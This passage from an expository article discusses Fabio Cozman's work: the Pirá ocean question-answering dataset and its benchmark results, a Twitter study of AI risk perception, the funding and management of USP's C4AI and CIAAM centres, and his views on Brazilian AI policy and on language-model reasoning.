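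The first version of Pirá had 2,261 sets of questions and answers, and the corrected version, Pirá 2.0, has 2,258. An announcement for the centre's first anniversary, carried by the Brazilian software industry association ABES, gives much larger figures of more than 160,000 pairs in English and 8,000 handmade pairs in Portuguese, but no counting method. The smaller figures, from the research papers, are the ones to use for the published dataset.

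Pirá 2.0 also adds Portuguese translations of the source texts, automatic paraphrases, labels for unanswerable questions and multiple-choice options. Pirozelli and colleagues used it to define six tasks. Four of them test whether a model can give or choose the right answer:

| Task | Best score in English | Best score in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without seeing the source text | 15.48 (GPT3-turbo) | 16.58 (PTT5) |
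| Answer with the source text | 51.27 (T5) | 37.53 (BERTimbau) |
| Find relevant passages, then answer | 48.11 (T5) | 31.23 (BERTimbau) |
| Choose one of five answers, with the text | 95.15% (GPT-4 and UnifiedQA) | not tested |

GPT3-turbo is the paper's name for the model behind ChatGPT at the time. T5 and UnifiedQA are smaller models that the group trained further on Pirá. PTT5 and BERTimbau are models for Brazilian Portuguese.

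The first three scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the reference is "large rivers carry sediment to the coast" and a model answers "sediment reaches the coast through large rivers". The answer is right, but only five of its seven words appear in the reference, so it scores about 71.

People also score low by this measure. The annotators' second answers scored 54.85 against the originals in English and 51.71 in Portuguese. In one example, the question was why ocean regions with high biodiversity matter. The first annotator listed fishing, oxygen, coastal protection and tourism, while the second mentioned the regions' importance in the life cycles of species with wider ranges. The source text supports both answers, but they have few words in common. T5's 51.27 is close to the human score, but this does not mean it understood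 the texts as well as a person.

The largest models' scores are even harder to interpret. GPT3-turbo's English score fell from 15.48 to 5.90 when it received the text containing the answer, and GPT-4's fell from 8.48 to 7.90. Pirozelli and colleagues found that both models often replied "Unknown" or "Not enough information provided". On the multiple-choice task, with the same kind of text, they were right about 95% of the time. The low scores seem to come more from the prompts and the scoring than from any inability to read the texts.

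A weakness of the multiple-choice task is that its wrong options are answers to other questions in the dataset, so some plainly don't fit the question. GPT-4 chose correctly 88.55% of the time without the source text, which suggests that the answer could often be worked out from the question and options alone or that the model had learned it in training.

In a fifth task, a program had to find the text on which a question was based. BM25, a simple keyword method, ranked the right text among its first six results more than 90% of the time and beat a neural network that compares meanings. The annotators had often reused words from the texts in their questions, which helped the keyword method.

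The sixth task was to recognise questions that have no answer. Pirá contains no deliberately unanswerable questions, so the group used those that annotators had rated as meaningless. Only 19 of the 198 test questions were of this kind. Pirozelli and colleagues report a slight gain for GPT3-turbo, which scored 87.37 in English and 89.39 in Portuguese, against 85.84 for labelling every question answerable. However, the GPT3-turbo scores match the plain percentage of correct labels (173 and 177 out of 198), while 85.84 matches a weighted average over the two classes. By the first measure, labelling every question answerable scores 90.4%, higher than GPT3-turbo in either language.

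These results date from 2023 and don't indicate what current models can do. Pirá remains useful mainly as a bilingual collection with traceable sources. The gap between the languages was the most relevant result for the planned agent, since many of its users would ask in Portuguese.

### How experts shaped the idea of AI risk

Cozman also studied public attitudes to AI with Hugo Neri, later one of his co-editors. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and why people began to associate AI with risk.

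Neri and Cozman used the social amplification of risk, a theory that Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. It holds that people learn about many dangers from others, and that experts, journalists and institutions can make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it. The change in perception then has its own effects, such as a loss of trust or demands for regulation. Neri and Cozman noted that for AI these effects could also be positive, such as new companies and research institutes.

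Neri and Cozman found that Twitter users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, the possibility that it could wipe out humanity. This idea became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. The study's references include a BBC report from December 2014 on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. They concluded that experts who took public positions, not any actual disaster, had driven the perception of risk.

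The timing fits this conclusion. Automated systems had already caused harm by then. In 2012, for example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a flood of mistaken orders to the stock market. But the timing does not show that experts caused the change, because press coverage, films and advances in AI could also have contributed. Neri and Cozman acknowledged that tracing how the message spread would require analyzing the network of users, which they left for further study. Neri returned to the subject in the book *Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Neri and Cordeiro, 2021), which discusses experts as people who conceive future risks.

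Twitter data are good for dating a change like this, because every post has a date and nobody has to remember what they thought years earlier. But the study supports a claim about public discussion more strongly than one about public opinion, because Twitter users are not a representative sample, a few very active accounts can produce many posts, and people may share a warning because it is striking or to mock it.

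Surveys can measure opinion more directly by putting the same questions to a chosen sample. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) compares the American public with AI experts. Both groups were highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, but the public worried more than the experts about job loss. Existential risk can dominate online discussion while people also have more everyday worries, so the survey does not contradict Neri and Cozman, whose data end in 2018.

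## Directing C4AI, and his public positions on AI

Pirá came out of C4AI, which Cozman has directed since it opened in 2020. As director, he has overseen research far from his own specialism, on subjects including strokes and Indigenous languages, and has spoken publicly about what Brazil should do about AI.

### How the centre began

FAPESP shares the cost of long-term university research with a company through its Engineering Research Centers programme. FAPESP and IBM signed a cooperation agreement in 2016, and at the end of 2018 they agreed to set up one of these centres for AI. They presented the call for proposals at an event on March 12, 2019, which the trade outlet T&B Petroleum covered in *Fapesp and IBM select partners for research center on artificial intelligence* (2019). According to ABES, a single institution or a consortium of groups from several institutions could apply.

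USP won later that year. IBM and FAPESP jointly chose international experts, who assessed the proposals on criteria including the make-up of the teams and the originality of the research plan. ABES reported a planned investment of up to US$20 million over at most ten years. IBM and FAPESP would each pay up to US$500,000 a year, and USP would pay up to US$1 million a year.

The partners had hoped to start in early 2020, but FAPESP's grant began in August, and they announced the opening at an online ceremony on October 13. *Center for Artificial Intelligence supported by FAPESP, IBM and USP starts operating* (Alisson, 2020) reports that FAPESP and IBM would each contribute R$2 million a year for five years, and USP R$4 million a year. This comes to R$8 million a year, or R$40 million over five years if USP paid its share throughout. USP's half covers laboratories, other facilities, teachers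 and staff, some of which the university might have paid for anyway.

The centre also lost some buying power before it opened. In 2019, when a dollar cost about R$4, US$500,000 was worth about R$2 million. By October 2020 a dollar cost about R$5.60, so the same R$2 million bought only about US$360,000 of imported equipment or foreign services.

### Management and research

Cozman's deputy is Claudio Pinhanez, who manages a research group on conversational systems at IBM Research Brazil. C4AI also names Pinhanez as a coordinator of its educational work and its partnerships with companies, so IBM helps run and fund the centre. An executive committee runs the centre, supervised by a steering committee and a strategy committee. Three other bodies advise it on industry and society, on diversity and inclusion, and on international research.

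At the opening, Cozman said he wanted problems that were strategic for Brazil, that Brazilian research could make a difference to and that IBM's researchers could contribute to. The centre began with five:

- **Agriculture:** models of cause and effect to support decisions about water and food security.
- **Environment:** answers to complex questions about the ocean off Brazil, such as what caused the oil slicks that appeared off the north-east in 2019.
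- **Health:** better diagnosis, treatment and rehabilitation for stroke patients, using network analysis and several kinds of medical data.
- **Language:** tools for Brazilian Portuguese as good as those for other languages.
- **Work and policy:** the effects of AI on jobs, and public policy for AI.

The environmental project was the closest to Cozman's own research. It combined machine learning with symbolic knowledge, which is facts and rules written in a form that a program can reason with. The knowledge and machine learning group that he and Peres lead works on the same combination for conversational agents. C4AI as a whole is based on the belief that AI can reach its next level only by combining machine learning with decision making, knowledge representation and reasoning. Cozman has publicly expressed much the same view.

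The programme has since changed, and FAPESP now lists four areas: Brazilian languages, climate and ocean prediction, conversational agents, and the state of AI and its effects on society. Health and agriculture no longer have their own areas, although C4AI created a network of researchers working on AI in food production, according to Swissnex, Switzerland's network for science and innovation abroad. The language work has expanded to Indigenous languages, most of which are at risk of disappearing by the end of the century. Pinhanez and Luciana Storto lead C4AI's project with IBM to develop tools for preserving and revitalising these languages, in partnership with Indigenous communities.

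### Results and present status

FAPESP highlights three results from the centre. One is a tool that combines several databases to find areas of a city where people risk going hungry. Another is a database and a set of models for predicting depression and anxiety from social media, which have produced preliminary results. The third is a system that makes shipping and other weather forecasts 20% more accurate, which the centre was testing at the Port of Santos.

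The 20% is hard to interpret because FAPESP doesn't explain how the researchers measured accuracy. If it refers to the average error, water-level forecasts that used to be off by an average of 10 centimetres would now be off by 8. If it refers to the share of correct forecasts, that share might have risen from 70% to 84%. FAPESP's summary also has no totals for papers, graduates or products in use. The three examples show how varied the work is, but they are not enough to judge what the centre achieved for R$8 million a year.

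It is unclear whether the centre still has its original funding. The later of FAPESP's two end dates for the grant, July 31, 2026, has passed. The 2019 plan allowed for up to ten years, so a renewal could fund the centre until 2030, but there is no confirmation that FAPESP granted one. CIAAM's *AI at USP* lists C4AI among current projects, backed by USP, FAPESP and IBM, and C4AI's own site still names Cozman and Pinhanez as its leaders. Both pages are undated, so they do not establish that IBM was still paying or Cozman was still director in late 2026.

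IBM and USP have also worked together outside the grant through the AI Alliance, an international group for open AI development that IBM helped to found and USP joined. Peres coordinates USP's part in the alliance's working group on tools for AI safety and trust. In *USP joins collaborative network to develop artificial intelligence based on open innovation*, Jornal da USP describes C4AI as the joint laboratory of USP and IBM and refers to their four-year partnership.

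### CIAAM and the Jairu cluster

Cozman's second centre, CIAAM, is part of the university's own structure and reports to the Rector's Office. C4AI runs a research programme with outside partners, while CIAAM is meant to connect AI researchers across USP, share computing resources with them and hold courses and debates.

The Rector's Office sent a draft resolution creating CIAAM to the university's lawyers on September 25, 2023, and the University Council approved it on November 21, according to USP's *Deliberação dos itens de Pauta* (2023). USP issued the resolution the next day. On December 5 the rector appointed Cozman as director and André de Carvalho, a computer scientist who heads USP's mathematics and computing institute in São Carlos, as his deputy. According to CIAAM, its bylaws date from May 2024.

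According to the internal file, USP (2023), CIAAM would bring together activities of C4AI and three other groups: IARA (smart cities), C2D (data science) and NILC (computational linguistics). This did not merge them, since CIAAM still lists C4AI, IARA and C2D as separate projects. The file puts the extra cost at R$137,589 a year, which covers only the allowances for the director and deputy, not staff, computers or research.

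Several people work for both centres. CIAAM's *Our Team* lists Peres on the steering committee and Fernando Osório as outreach coordinator, a post he also holds at C4AI. Other members come from law, medicine and the humanities. CIAAM also recruits its own researchers. CIAAM (2025) advertises two postdoctoral fellowships based at USP's Institute of Advanced Studies.

The file sets two-year terms, which the rector can renew. Cozman's first term would therefore have ended in December 2025, shortly before a new rector, Aluísio Segurado, took office on January 25, 2026. The undated team page still names Cozman as director, but his reappointment is unconfirmed.

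CIAAM also houses a computing cluster called Jairu, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Research Unit. Carlotti Junior and Segurado (2026), USP's outgoing and incoming rectors, presented it in *A USP faz o futuro do Brasil acontecer* as one of the university's three main new research projects. Jairu uses Nvidia's B200 processors, and the rectors wrote that it would allow USP to develop large language models in Portuguese. Such models could help with a problem seen in the Pirá tests, where models answered less well in Portuguese than in English.

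The rectors called Jairu the largest machine of its type in Latin America and its technology the newest in the world. The claim about its technology was already out of date, because Nvidia had begun shipping a successor to the B200 in 2025. The rectors did not give the number of processors or the cost, so it is hard to tell how large a model Jairu could train.

### Criticism of USP's ties with companies

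The criticism most relevant to the two centres concerns the university as a whole. In *“Empreendedorismo” bilionário, a face real da “inovação” na USP*, published in the magazine of USP's teaching staff association, Pomar and Hebmüller (2024) argue that successive rectors have pushed a public university towards the market. They object to a 2021 policy that treats innovation and entrepreneurship as inseparable from teaching and research. They also estimate that paid courses and consultancy by USP teachers, mostly through private foundations, brought in R$514 million in 2023, of which the university kept about a tenth.

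Pomar and Hebmüller's targets include USP's greenhouse gas research centre, RCGI, which opened an office in Amsterdam in partnership with Shell. The University Council had approved RCGI and CIAAM in the same session, with the same kind of management. They also recall that in 2018 USP's innovation agency invited staff to an "IBM Week" of talks on subjects such as blockchain. C4AI is not among their main examples, but their argument could apply to it, because IBM helped choose the experts who assessed the bids and an IBM manager is the centre's deputy director.

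In C4AI's favour, IBM promised a quarter of the budget, with the rest coming from public institutions. A centre that put profit first would also be unlikely to study Indigenous languages and hunger. In 2019 FAPESP's scientific director, Carlos Henrique de Brito Cruz, said that IBM would not simply be buying research, because its own researchers in São Paulo would take part. That answers the charge of contract research, but leaves open how much influence IBM has over the choice of subjects.

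Cozman was more cautious in the interview that Calvi published in July 2024, a few months before the article. He said that such partnerships were fairly new in Brazil and that the country was still learning how to make them work and how to assess their real impact. He was not replying to the staff association, but the lack of overall figures for C4AI is an example of the gap he acknowledged.

### National policy and the shortage of people

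In the same interview, Cozman said that Brazilians talked a lot about how to regulate AI and little about how to develop it at home. The government had written policies and strategies but had not backed them with clear resources. The Senate was then considering a general law on AI, which it passed that December. On July 30, less than three weeks after the interview, the federal government presented a national AI plan with about R$23 billion up to 2028. The plan promised the resources he had said were missing, although he had asked for investment that would build lasting capacity, which takes time.

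He thought Brazil already had something to build on. He placed it between 15th and 20th in the world for scientific output on AI, citing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). CIAAM's *Boosting innovation in Artificial Intelligence* puts it between 12th and 18th for publications over the past decade, using data from FAPESP and the OECD. Cozman also pointed to the good data that Brazil's space research and statistics institutes produce, and to companies that invest in research in return for lower taxes. He expected finance and human resources to remain important users of AI, alongside established Brazilian strengths such as farming and oil.

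Cozman worried most about a severe shortage of trained people. More AI specialists were leaving Brazil, and companies there were competing for those who stayed. He wanted the country to train many more specialists, so that some would start successful businesses and give others a reason to stay.

Giordano Cabral, whom the magazine interviewed alongside Cozman, saw the problem differently. Cabral chairs the board of CESAR, an innovation institute in Recife. He considered talent to be Brazil's main resource, but thought the country lacked infrastructure, a thriving market and closer links between universities and companies. He recalled that in the 1990s Recife trained computer scientists to an international standard but had no local market to employ them, which is why CESAR was founded. The example suggests that training alone could increase emigration. Cozman's plan also depends on new businesses,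 so the two men differ mainly on which shortage to tackle first.

### Risk and regulation

Despite his remark about regulation, Cozman does not dismiss the risks of AI. In an undated slide presentation, *Invernos e Verões da Inteligência Artificial*, he asked whether creating an artificial intelligence would be possible and whether it would be acceptable. He thought it would be possible, but said the result would not be "human", "general" or "ideal". He described the second question as still under discussion and listed ethics, discrimination and the job market as issues. He also gave examples of errors and hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

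These are more everyday concerns than human extinction, which he and Neri had found to dominate talk of AI risk on Twitter. In 2024 he again mentioned jobs, saying AI could have a large effect on the labour market. He thought Brazilians nevertheless felt little hostility towards AI, though he called this a subjective impression.

In Jornal da USP's *A sociedade precisa se preparar para usar a IA*, Cozman discussed recommendations from a working group of 15 scholars at the Brazilian Academy of Sciences on how Brazil could advance in AI and use it responsibly. FAPESP also lists him in connection with an article in its magazine, *Pesquisa FAPESP*, on the challenges of regulating AI. He made his statement about the balance between regulation and development in 2024, before the Senate vote and the national plan, and his view may have changed since.

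### Whether language models can reason

In the 2024 interview, Cozman said he found language models impressive and doubted that anyone would have predicted their success from the way they were built. But he said they often made mistakes and could not be guaranteed to be correct. He believed that a more refined intelligence would need programs that form internal models of the world and reason about them. Language models could help build these, but did not seem to him sufficient for sophisticated reasoning, which would require adding knowledge representation and logical reasoning to machine learning.

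In July 2025, a year after the interview, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That score was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker.

These results count strongly against the first half of his claim, that language models are not enough for sophisticated reasoning. Solving Olympiad problems requires long, original arguments, which is sophisticated reasoning by any ordinary standard. Cozman was speaking about the models of mid-2024, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to reason. But that training extended the approach he doubted rather than replacing it with the explicit models of the world he had in mind.

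The second half, about the need for logic, holds up better. The olympiad proofs came with no guarantee of correctness, so people had to grade them. A proof checker such as Lean uses formal logic to supply the guarantee that Cozman found missing in language models. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms or earlier results under fixed rules. A model can also use the checker while it works, submitting a step and revising it if the checker reports an error, so logic helps with the search for a proof as well as the final check.

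This combination is looser than the one he described, because the model can produce the argument without any logical machinery of its own. It also works only for problems that can be stated formally. A checker that can confirm a theorem cannot confirm what caused an oil slick or whether an answer about the ocean is complete, so a language model's answers to such questions still come without a guarantee.

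Cozman was working on this problem at the time of the interview. In *A big challenge*, a short paper for a Brazilian seminar on the grand challenges of computing, Cozman, Peres and colleagues (2024) proposed the challenge of developing tools to guarantee that language models behave in a robust and controlled way. His program dPASP puts a neural network and logical rules into the same model, which goes further than using a separate checker.
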